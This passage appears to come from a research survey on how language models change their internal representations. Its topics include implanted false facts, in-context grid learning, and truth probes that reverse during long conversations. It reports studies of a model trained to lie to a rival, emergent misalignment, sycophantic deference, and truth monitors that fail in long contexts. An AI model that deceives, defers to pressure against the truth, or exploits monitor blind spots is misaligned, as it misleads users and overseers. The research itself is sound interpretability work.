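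The request implied that the text contained an error, but the model needed more than that hint to pick out the law of gravity. A similar hint did not work on another model, which had been trained to believe that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022, when in fact they had voted against doing so. Asked what was false in a text that said the amendment had passed, this model made a confused remark about when a ban took effect and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

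The original Llama could presumably already calculate with an inverse cube law if a problem specified one, so fine-tuning may not have taught the gravity model a new rule. It may only have made the inverse cube law the model's default in physics problems, while other requests still bring up the inverse square law. That would be rule selection, even though the new default is stored in the weights.

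Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues shows that training can keep two sets of facts apart in this way. They fine-tuned a model on conversations that treated a false fact as true, each with an instruction to pretend that it was. Without the instruction, the model no longer answered as if the fact were true. Merely labelling the training documents as false had little effect, except when the facts were egregiously false. The researchers suggest that the instruction confines what the model learns to a role it is playing.

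When a model trained on documents asserts a plausible false fact, simple pretence is a poor explanation. Slocum and colleagues also told an unedited model to pretend that a false fact was true. It often dropped the pretence when they asked it to examine its beliefs, or when a false answer would have harmed someone. In these situations, models trained on documents kept asserting false facts much more consistently if the facts were subtle or concerned recent events. These models may have lost the original fact or still hold it in a form that none of the questions brought out.

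Further training could help decide between the two. One could take a model with the inverse cube law and fine-tune it on a single consequence of the inverse square law, such as the length of Mars's year. If the rest of the old physics came back at once, the model had probably kept it. A model that had lost the old law would need many more examples to learn it again.

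## Learning the structure of a new world from the context

The synthetic documents explicitly described a false world, including its law of gravity. In a new environment, a model usually gets no description and has to work out the structure from a stream of observations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, tested whether a language model can do this from its context while its weights stay fixed. They created new relationships between words that the model already knew.

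### A grid behind a list of words

Park and colleagues placed 16 words with unrelated meanings, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They then took a random walk across the grid, moving at each step to the word above, below, left or right of the current one, and listed the words in order. The model received only this list. The task is called *graph tracing*, where a graph is a set of points with links between some of them, such as a grid or a ring. The model predicts the next word, and any neighbour of the last word counts as correct. The score is the total probability the model gives to those neighbours.

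Most of the experiments used the language model Llama-3.1-8B. To find out how it represented the words, the researchers averaged each word's activations over the last 50 positions and plotted the averages along their first two *principal components*, the directions in which they varied most. The plot showed no grid when the list was short, but when it was long, each word appeared next to its neighbours. In a second experiment, the words lay on a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

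A plot shows only two directions out of thousands, so the researchers also measured the fit with the *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when neighbours in the graph have similar activations. The normalised version is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Park and colleagues mainly used the top half alone, which a model could also lower by making all its activations more alike. Dividing by the total over all pairs prevents this.

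Suppose three words lie on a line in the order apple, sand, math, and the network has one activation. If its values for the three words are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours are 1 and 1, and the squared distance between apple and math is 4, so $E=2/6$. If sand is instead at 2 and math at 1, the squared distances between neighbours are 4 and 1, and $E=5/6$. The squared distances total 6 in both cases, but neighbours account for a larger share in the second.

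As the list of words grew, the energy fell, and it reached its minimum shortly before the accuracy started to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to make valid predictions.

### Copying neighbours

Andy Arditi offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). An *induction circuit* is a pair of attention mechanisms that predicts the next word by copying what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is one of its neighbours, so the model can always give a valid answer by copying, without a map.

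One half of the circuit, the *previous-token heads*, adds information about the preceding word to the current one. This alone can produce a map-like picture. Let the three words on the line start with unrelated activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ of equal length. Only sand ever comes before apple or math, while apple and math come before sand equally often. If each word's average simply adds the average of its predecessors, the results are

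$$a'=a+b,\qquad b'=b+\tfrac12(a+c),\qquad c'=c+b.$$

The middle word $b'$ is now the midpoint of $a'$ and $c'$, so the three are evenly spaced on a line. The normalised energy has dropped from $2/3$ to $1/3$, the same as for the perfect arrangement, although no step in the calculation identifies a line. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on the 4×4 grid, and the grid was visible after one round of mixing.

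To test this in Llama, Arditi switched off attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. The intact model put about 90% of its probability on valid neighbours after a thousand words. Without the 32 strongest induction heads, this fell to about 40%, but the plot still showed the grid. Without the 32 strongest previous-token heads, it fell to about 30% and the grid broke up. Switching off 32 other heads left the probability at about 85%. A model can therefore keep the grid in its activations and still do badly at graph tracing. Arditi acknowledges that this account doesn't explain why the grid appears only late, even though the previous-token heads work from the start of the list.

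The grid may still contribute to accuracy. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by Ransome on a personal blog, found that removing the three directions that held most of the grid reduced accuracy from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. But the three grid directions also contain traces of each word's neighbours, which the copying circuit may need, so the drop doesn't show that the model uses a map.

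In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama both copies from the context and infers the structure. They mixed stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, using the same 16 words, and found both layouts in the activations at once, in separate directions. They also replaced the activations at the end of a ring prompt with those from a grid prompt that ended on the same word. The predictions shifted almost completely to the grid's neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, where the circuit could have copied them before the researchers moved the activations. Their version of the normalised energy also got slightly worse as the list grew, rising from 0.785 to 0.828.

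A model can continue the walk using only a record of which words have followed which others. To test whether it has learned the grid, researchers need a task that it can't solve by copying.

### Two steps down

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues designed such a task in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026). They call a representation *deployable* for a particular context if it causally affects the model's response to that context, and *inert* if one can read it from the activations but it has no such effect. The same representation may therefore be inert for one task and deployable for another. A representation is *flexibly* deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

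They first made a small change to graph tracing. In the *prefilled condition*, the walk is the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model only has to continue it. In the *instruction condition*, the walk is in the user's message and the model names the next word in its reply, a few formatting tokens later. Four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights) reliably gave a valid word in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. Their activations fitted the graph equally well or slightly better in the instruction condition. Arditi's account would explain the difference, because an induction circuit looks up what followed the current token, and in the instruction condition that token is a formatting token instead of a word on the grid.

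In the second task, *adaptive world modelling*, the model gets examples after the walk that pair each of several words with another according to a rule, such as the word two steps down on the grid. It must then apply the rule to a new word. Paired words are never next to each other in the walk, so copying neighbours does not help.

The open models did poorly. Their best results on the 4×4 grid were about 40%, both for this two-step rule and for a one-step rule. Picking a neighbour at random would score 33% on the one-step rule. The two-step score is probably no more impressive. Only eight pairs of words on the grid are two steps apart in this direction, and each of the 16 words belongs to exactly one pair. The six example pairs and the new word account for 13 words, which leaves three possible answers. A model that knew nothing about the grid but never repeated a word from the examples would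 be right a third of the time.

To test whether the models failed because they couldn't work out the rule, Lepori and colleagues gave them the coordinates of every word and then the same examples. Accuracy rose a great deal, exceeding 75% on the 4×4 grid for some models. These models could therefore apply the rule to a grid, and their activations during the walk reflected a grid, but they could not apply the rule to that grid. The activations for the same words also fitted the grid less well in the examples than during the walk, and longer walks did not help.

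Learning a model of an environment from the context thus requires at least that the network encode the structure and that later computations be able to use it. Othello-GPT was trained to do both, because whatever it learned about the board helped it predict legal moves. A language model given a new grid in its context has had no such training on that grid, so its later layers must already be able to use a grid encoded in that form, even though they weren't trained on those activations.

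"Inert" is still a strong word for these results. Lepori and colleagues did not edit the activations. They inferred that the models don't use the grid because the models gave wrong answers and the fit was poorer in the examples, but a model could use the grid and still make mistakes. If the grid in the activations is only a by-product of mixing neighbours, as Arditi suggests, the models' failures are less surprising, since they may never have had coordinates to use.

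Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could avoid the problem by describing the map in words. Lepori and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, all from 2025 and since superseded, on walks of 1,500 words. Some did fairly well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models gave nearly perfect answers when the prompt included the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. This was a lenient test, since it did not check where they placed the words. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with written reasoning switched off.

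### Practice on other grids

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) finds that models do better if the prompt first shows them the whole task on other grids. Each demonstration contains a random walk, the examples for the two-step rule and a question with its answer. The words are fruit names, arranged differently in each demonstration so that the model can't copy the answer from an earlier grid. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three demonstrations, all with the same words in the same places.

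Demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine models that Matsutani and colleagues tested. GPT-6.1-Terra, with its written reasoning switched off, exceeded 80% accuracy after 32 demonstrations. Demonstrations helped even when they came from graphs of a different shape, such as a grid whose opposite edges join up.

The researchers found no sign of a better map that could explain the improvement. They fitted a linear probe to the activations of the six open models. The probe reduces each word to a few numbers and uses the distance between two words' numbers to predict whether the words are neighbours. Its score is how often it ranks a pair of neighbours above a pair that are not neighbours, and guessing gives 0.5. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the three Qwen3 models they studied most closely, the average score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The normalised energy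 hardly changed either.

The 0.5 score comes from random numbers that contain no information about the walk. Random numbers mixed with those of their neighbours, as in Arditi's toy model, would score higher, so the probe does not establish that the model has anything like rows and columns. It does show that information about neighbours was present all along in some form.

Demonstrations instead changed where this information was, by turning the plane that the probe uses. In the last layer, a probe fitted without demonstrations scored 0.66 on activations from prompts with 16 of them, compared with 0.74 for a probe fitted on such prompts. The overlap between the two planes corresponds to an angle of about 64°, whereas the planes for 16 and 32 demonstrations were only about 20° apart, so the representation changed much more over the first 16 demonstrations than over the next 16. The average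 activation of the words also shifted, in a direction almost at right angles to the plane. That angle means little on its own, because a random direction in a space of 2,560 dimensions is typically about 88° from any given plane, and adding the same shift to every word would not affect a probe that measures distances between words.

### Does the new position make the grid usable?

Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the move puts the grid where later computations can read it. To test this, they erased the directions that carried information about neighbours and measured how much the log probability of the right answer fell. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. The table shows the average fall for Qwen3-4B on the 4×4 grid.

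| What they erased | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with information about neighbours | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Relative to the control, erasing the grid did more damage with demonstrations than without. This held for all 15 combinations of three Qwen3 models and five graphs, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. But as the table shows, the difference can arise because random damage matters less with demonstrations, as it did in all 15 cases. The absolute damage from erasing the grid rose in eight cases and fell in seven. As a share of the original probability, however, it did tend to be greater with demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows only in a relative sense that the models use the grid more with demonstrations, and the result depends on how damage is measured.

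The rise in accuracy has a second explanation. Only three words are left after the examples, so a model can improve a lot by learning from the demonstrations that the answer is never a word that has just appeared. Matsutani and colleagues tested this by shuffling the walk for the final question, which removes all information about the grid. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their improvement came from elimination. The three commercial models did clearly worse, so they must have used the order of the walk. The Qwen3 models still did better than chance when choosing among the three remaining words, so elimination does not fully explain their improvement.

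The behavioural evidence and the mechanistic evidence therefore come from different models. The best evidence that demonstrations help a model use the grid comes from commercial models whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Researchers ran the probes and interventions on small open models, which mostly solved the task another way. The two findings may well describe the same process, but nobody has yet observed both in the same model.

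Two other observations fit the idea that demonstrations make the grid easier to use. With demonstrations, the words in the examples matched the grid better, whereas Lepori and colleagues had found a poorer match there. At the position where it gives its answer, the model also attended more to the walk and less to the examples. Demonstrations helped on other tasks too, including Othello, where the model was given a list of moves but not told what the game was. They also helped on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 2, which supply all their examples at the start, unlike the interactive ARC-AGI-3. But these puzzles were scored by the cell, and copying the input gets more than half the cells right.

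### A temporary model beside the old one

The grid does not persist after the prompt ends, and in the next prompt "apple" starts out as a fruit again. This does not rule out revision, just as it did not for the regression networks that fitted new lines from examples. The rule for which words may follow a given word is also new, because the researchers chose the layout at random.

The variables may change as well, depending on how the model solves the task. If it only copies neighbours, it has used an existing procedure to learn a list of permitted steps, and its description of the words is unchanged. If it can also find the word two steps down, it needs something like a row and a column for each word, and these would be new variables. The model could not have looked them up, since "apple" has no row in ordinary text. But its training data may well have included many grids, so it could select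 a familiar layout and only fill in the words. The commercial models' success with demonstrations is the best sign of new variables so far, but most of these demonstrations came from the same kind of grid as the question, so the models may also have used them to select the layout.

In an experiment with the days of the week, context added a new structure without removing the old one. Language models represent the days in a circle, from Monday to Sunday. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days on a ring in a different order and gave Llama pairs of neighbours from this ring. The old circle remained in the first two principal components of the activations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model predicted well according to the new order once it had enough context.

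This is a sensible response to the prompt, because a list in which "Friday" often follows "Monday" doesn't contradict the calendar. Under AGM theory, the model had nothing to give up, so minimal change would mean keeping both the calendar and the order in the list. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model would revise its calendar if it had to. To test that, the context would have to include a statement that the days themselves now come in another order, and the questions would have to depend on that order, for instance by asking how long someone who leaves on Monday and returns on Friday has been away.

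In the Atlantis experiment, what the network learned in its weights from distances did not help it with the other tasks, much as the open language models could continue a walk but not find the word two steps down. The causes may be different. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) warns against applying findings about graphs in the context to graphs stored in weights. Fine-tuning on distances changed the weights that any later question would rely on, whereas a walk in the prompt does not change them. Demonstrations in the prompt may therefore help a language model use a new grid, but they give no reason to expect that similar demonstrations would have put Atlantis on the shared map.

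## Whether a shifted representation is a changed belief

The grid of words contradicted nothing that the language models had already learned, but a conversation can. For example, a model that normally denies being conscious may spend several turns claiming that it is. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that such a conversation can reverse the output of a probe for true answers, which then rates "no" as true before the conversation and "yes" as true after it. The model may have changed its belief, but many of the results would also fit if it were playing a role or if the probe no longer measured what it measured before.

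### A direction for factuality

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They had another language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and rewrite each one so the opposite answer was correct. This balance stops a probe from succeeding just by detecting the word "yes". They gave Gemma every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it processed the answer. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear probe that outputs a probability, to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Its weights define a direction in the activations, which the researchers call "factuality".

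Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, before the conversion to a probability. With $a_i^+$ for the correct answer and $a_i^-$ for the incorrect one, the *margin* is

$$\text{margin}=\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big].$$

If the correct "No" scores 2 and the incorrect "Yes" scores $-1$, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are $-1$ and 1.5, it adds $-2.5$, and the probe now rates the wrong answer as more factual. Lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin, which is useful because one of the conversations somewhat lowered the scores of all answers, correct or not.

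### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The prompt then gives two examples, including the claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethics, found in the same way, also reversed.

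The direction probably marked the answer the situation called for, rather than a new belief in Gemma that the Earth is larger than the sun. In ordinary conversation, the answer called for is nearly always the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls complete agreement between two labels *perfect aliasing* and studies it with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe fitted on those trials could be reading either.

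Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A probe fitted on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It ranked the bits in almost exactly the reverse order. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the true bit was still readable. However, that probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit.

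Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They fitted a new direction on general questions, both with an empty context and with the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to mark the true answer regardless of which answer the prompt called for. They used this more robust direction in their later experiments.

### Two conversations

One conversation came from earlier published work and was about a model's consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, centres of energy in some Indian traditions, and ends up calling itself a god. Other models had produced both conversations, but the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had given the replies. At several points they tested Gemma on general questions and on questions about the topic, such as whether it has subjective experiences.

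The margin stayed positive throughout for general questions but became negative in both conversations for questions about the topic. Gemma's answers, measured by accuracy, changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
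| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The general facts looked stable partly because the researchers chose a layer where the probe still worked on general questions in these conversations. But the pattern was similar in the other layers where they could read factuality reliably, and Gemma kept answering the general questions well. After calling itself a god, though, Gemma also did worse on questions about what it is, so the effect did spread beyond the topic in one respect.

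The reversal also seems to depend on model size. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change, perhaps because it uses its context less.

### What brings the reversal about

Lampinen and colleagues also held a live conversation about consciousness with Gemma, following the original user's side as closely as they could. The readings reversed much as they had in the replay, so the reversal did not depend on whether Gemma had produced the conversation.

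In another script, two language models argue about whether they are conscious. Gemma's readings swung back and forth as the script had it speak for one side and then the other. Stories had much less effect than the conversations. The readings hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a story, at a user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved more after a story about a language model with its own name becoming conscious.

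The reversal could also be partly undone. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the scripted response criticises those replies as misleading. The margin for chakras then moved back towards the correct answers but stayed below zero.

### From a reading to a belief

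The case for a changed belief can be put as a short argument:

1. The direction marks what the model takes to be true.
2. After the conversation, its readings on the topic have reversed.
3. Therefore the model's beliefs about the topic have changed.

The second premise is well supported for the few conversations tested. The first is more doubtful because it has to hold after the conversation as well as before it. If Gemma is playing a role, the direction may mark what its current character would claim. If the probe has lost its meaning, the direction may have tracked truth in the contexts used to fit the probe but something else in a long conversation.

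Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation, and their best evidence is the argument between two sides about consciousness. An ideal Bayesian observer would change its opinion as evidence came in, but not according to whose turn it was to speak. Gemma's readings changed with the speaker, even though successive turns shared nearly all their text.

The direction could still mark what the current speaker sincerely believes, even though it was fitted on opposite day. Someone who plays that game still knows the real answers, and everyone involved understands that the stated ones are false. This reading would explain why the direction does not reverse on opposite day but does when the speaker is a mystic. It would also explain why a story barely affects the direction, since a novelist does not claim that the plot is true. The reading fits the results well, but the experiments were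 not designed to test it.

A probe can also track the answer a model has settled on rather than whether that answer is true. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then used it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. When the user asked again and the model was still wrong, the probe's score rose for 79 of 80 questions, which should not have happened if it measured truth. On questions not used in the fitting, the pattern held for this model but not for four others, so it is a risk with particular probes and not a general rule. The finding is relevant here because the replayed scripts contain many claims that Gemma had apparently already made.

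### Personas that hardly move the probe

If role-play explains the reversal, other roles should have a similar effect. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play historical characters. A model playing Darwin, for instance, should accept that light travels through an invisible ether. They compared false statements that people of the period believed with false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected.

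When given a prompt describing the character, the model always identified itself as that person, but the truth probe still placed the period's beliefs close to other falsehoods. For all 15 characters, those beliefs scored slightly higher than falsehoods the character would have rejected, but they still scored as false.

Fine-tuning gave more varied results. The table compares three methods. Shift is how far false statements moved on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. To measure how firmly the model held a claim, the researchers wrote the claim as the model's own statement, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

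| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claim defended | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a longer procedure for instilling a personality | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model shows *emergent misalignment* when training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. The figures in that row are for statements such as denials of historical atrocities, so the rows differ in the kind of statement as well as in the training.

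The first row is what we would expect if the model were acting. The third is closer to a changed belief, because the model also keeps to its claims under pressure and in later reasoning. The middle row shows that behaviour and probe results can diverge. Character training made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, but shifted the probe less than half as much.

These results make role-play a less complete explanation of what happened in Gemma, because prompting a model to play Darwin is clearly role-play and it produced no reversal. But the experiments differ in the model, the topics and the length of the role. Sturgeon and colleagues also took readings from whole statements, while Lampinen and colleagues took them from yes/no answers, and a "yes" may carry more information than a plain statement about what the speaker would say next. Sturgeon and colleagues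 found that their truth direction was almost at right angles to a direction for what the character would endorse. Lampinen and colleagues did not report such a comparison.

### Context as evidence about the speaker

The gap between role and belief narrows if one asks what the belief is about. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a context as evidence about hidden concepts, one of which could be the kind of speaker whose words the model is continuing. They found that behaviour changes along an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. In a simple form, the probability of behaving as the concept suggests after $N$ examples is

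$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha})\big)},$$

where $b$ sets the starting point and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ how fast the evidence adds up. With $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, $p$ is 0.12 after 4 examples, 0.5 after 16 and 0.98 after 64. Evidence that builds up steadily can thus produce a rather sudden switch. Adding a direction to the activations, known as *steering*, moved the curves in Llama-3.1-8B, and Bigelow and colleagues explain this as a change in the model's belief state.

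On this account, Gemma could infer from the chakras conversation that the speaker is a mystic. Mystics and scientists agree about general facts, such as whether sound travels in a vacuum, so the readings for those facts would stay the same, while the readings for chakras would reverse. Gemma would have changed its belief about who is speaking, but not its beliefs about chakras. In the terms used for the machine with two modes, this would be a state update or a choice among characters learned in training, not a revision. However, Bigelow and colleagues did not study these conversations, and a curve that fits behaviour does not prove that the model represents such a probability.

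### Beliefs measured from outside

Some researchers avoid the problem of interpreting a direction by defining belief through behaviour. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, let context build up, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts. Newer models have since replaced both.

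Geng and colleagues also had the models choose between tools, where each choice implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after debate. Tool choices are better evidence of belief than stated opinions, because a belief ought to affect what a model does. But Geng and colleagues point out that neither has to match what a model represents internally.

A model may also change its answer under pressure through a mechanism largely separate from its representation of truth. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), steering Gemma-3 along a direction for truthfulness made its answers more accurate but did little to stop users from talking it out of them. Steering it along another direction, fitted to deference itself, reduced that deference.

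### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the representation is mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it stays consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of statements.
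- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way for every subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy and uniformity conflict in the chakras conversation. If we say that Gemma still represents the truth about chakras along the original direction, we have to read that direction one way for sound in space and the opposite way for chakras. Herrmann and Levinstein count a sign that depends on the subject as a failure of uniformity. If we read the direction the same way throughout, we keep uniformity but have to accept that Gemma now holds false beliefs about chakras. The reversal alone gives no reason to prefer either reading.

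Other tests could separate the three explanations better. The table shows what each predicts.

| Test after the conversation | Changed belief | Role | Probe without its old meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the probe with the model's answers | They agree | They agree | They come apart |
| End the role | The new answer stays | The old answer returns | No clear prediction |
| Ask for a decision that depends on the claim but lies outside the role | It follows the new claim | It follows the old one | No clear prediction |

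The evidence so far suggests that the direction did not completely lose its meaning. Gemma got every question about chakras wrong just when the probe's readings for them reversed, so the direction still tracked its answers. The agreement was imperfect, though, since the margin for general facts fell after the exchange in which the model criticised itself, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

That exchange also comes closest to the second test, but its result is ambiguous. The readings moved only part of the way back, and because the scripted reply called the earlier claims misleading, it could have persuaded the model as well as ended its role. The third test could be run by asking Gemma, after the chakras conversation, to plan the equipment for a hospital and checking whether the plan includes equipment for measuring chakras. Geng and colleagues' tool choices come near this, but they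 concern moral and political positions, where there is often no agreed fact.

Testing for coherence requires more than the original yes/no questions. A model that has come to believe in chakras should also reject differently worded denials that they exist and accept what follows from their existence. The tests of belief depth similarly looked for the consequences of an implanted fact. Lampinen and colleagues could not test for use, that is, whether the same representation helps to produce the answer, because they read the activations after the answer had appeared.

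Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should change over time. They suggest it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation, so that new information does not generally make a model drop certain beliefs. By that standard, readings that reverse whenever the speaker changes are poor candidates for beliefs about consciousness. They could still be good evidence of what the model represents about the speaker.

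### Probes that move between contexts

A probe that works in short prompts needs testing in every kind of context where someone wants to rely on it. This is hard because researchers can either keep one probe fixed or fit a new one for each context, and the two methods can give opposite results. Jayabahu compared them on Llama-3.1-8B with 14 instructions to deceive a rival. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes fitted anew for each instruction scored between 0.080 and 1.000, and the low scores make it look as though some instructions had reversed the representation of truth. For one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on held-out ally trials. But a fixed probe isn't always the better choice, because when the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, one fixed probe fell to 0.282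 while newly fitted ones reached 1.000.

Context can also turn a direction gradually. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement they subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one and measured the angle between the two differences,

$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_{\text{with}}\cdot v_{\text{without}}}{\lVert v_{\text{with}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{without}}\rVert}.$$

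The angle was close to 90° in early layers and smallest in the middle layers, and it was larger for passages that contradicted the model's knowledge than for passages that agreed with it. But swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both difference vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. The result therefore shows that context alters the contrast between supporting and refuting a claim, but it is weaker evidence about truth itself.

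Training a probe on varied data helps it generalise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes fitted on several kinds of factual statement transferred well among them in Llama-3.3-70B, but missed lies told to please a user or in situations that called for lying. A probe fitted on all these kinds together did well on each. This approach requires labelled examples of every kind, which are not available in advance for a new conversation.

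Steering has the same weakness. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer, where an edit can still affect it. In an empty context, pushing Gemma along this direction made "yes" more likely. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still had roughly its original effect, so steering that worked in one long context did not necessarily work in another.

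The problem also affects methods that don't use truth labels. Researchers usually interpret each feature that a sparse autoencoder finds as having the same meaning throughout a text. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability methods need to account for how representations change as a text goes on, and Lampinen and colleagues agree. If a feature is labeled "factual" based on short prompts but later responds to whatever the current speaker claims, a monitor that relies on the label will pass a false answer as true.

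## Revising a model of the environment while acting in it

In the conversations about consciousness and chakras, Gemma had no way to check a claim against anything outside the text. A system that acts in an environment can compare its predictions with what happens at every step. To benefit from these comparisons, it has to store what it learns. One option is a separate prediction module, whose weights change as it trains on new experience. Another is a collection of hypotheses in text or code, which can change while the language model stays frozen.

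### Retraining a prediction module

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Model-based* reinforcement learning adds a module that predicts the effects of actions, as in Schmidhuber's 1990 design, so the system can compare actions before trying them.

Suppose a robot slides crates across a floor. Its module predicts that a push of strength $u$ will move a crate $\hat d = wu$ metres, and earlier training has set $w=2$. Then someone polishes the floor, so the same push now moves a crate $3u$ metres. The robot's goal is to move a crate 6 metres.

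1. *Predict*: according to the module, a push of 3 will move the crate 6 metres.
2. *Act*: the robot pushes with strength 3.
3. *Compare*: the crate moves $d=9$ metres, so the error is 3.
4. *Retrain*: with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight becomes $w+0.1\,(d-\hat d)\,u = 2+0.1\times3\times3=2.9$.

For the next crate, the robot chooses a push of $6/2.9\approx2.07$, which moves the crate 6.2 metres. With further pushes, $w$ approaches 3. This change in $w$ is a revision in the strict sense, because $w$ is part of the rule and the module had never learned a rule for polished floors.

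The result depends on which data the module trains on. Many systems also train on stored experience to avoid forgetting. If the store held 100 equally strong pushes, 90 from before the polishing and 10 from after, the best fit would be $w=2.1$. The old data were correct when the robot collected them but are now misleading.

If only half the floor is polished, no single value of $w$ works, and $w$ will rise and fall as the robot crosses between the halves. The module needs another variable, the crate's position. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works. They call a system an "Evolver" if it revises its own model when predictions keep failing and replanning within the existing model does not help. They also expect it to gather its own evidence and to validate each update before relying on it, which the simple loop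 above doesn't do. A large network could take the position as an input from the start, but it might have lost some of its plasticity by the time the floor changes.

The loop can also miss errors that the system would find only by running an experiment. If the module wrongly predicts that crates get stuck in a certain doorway, the robot will never push one through it, and so will never collect the data that would correct the prediction.

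### Rules outside the network

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, built a system that runs such experiments. Its language model stays frozen, and it records what it learns about the environment in a separate store, which is empty at the start. Each entry is a hypothesis of the form

$$C\land A\Rightarrow Y,$$

meaning that if condition $C$ holds, action $A$ will have the observable consequence $Y$.

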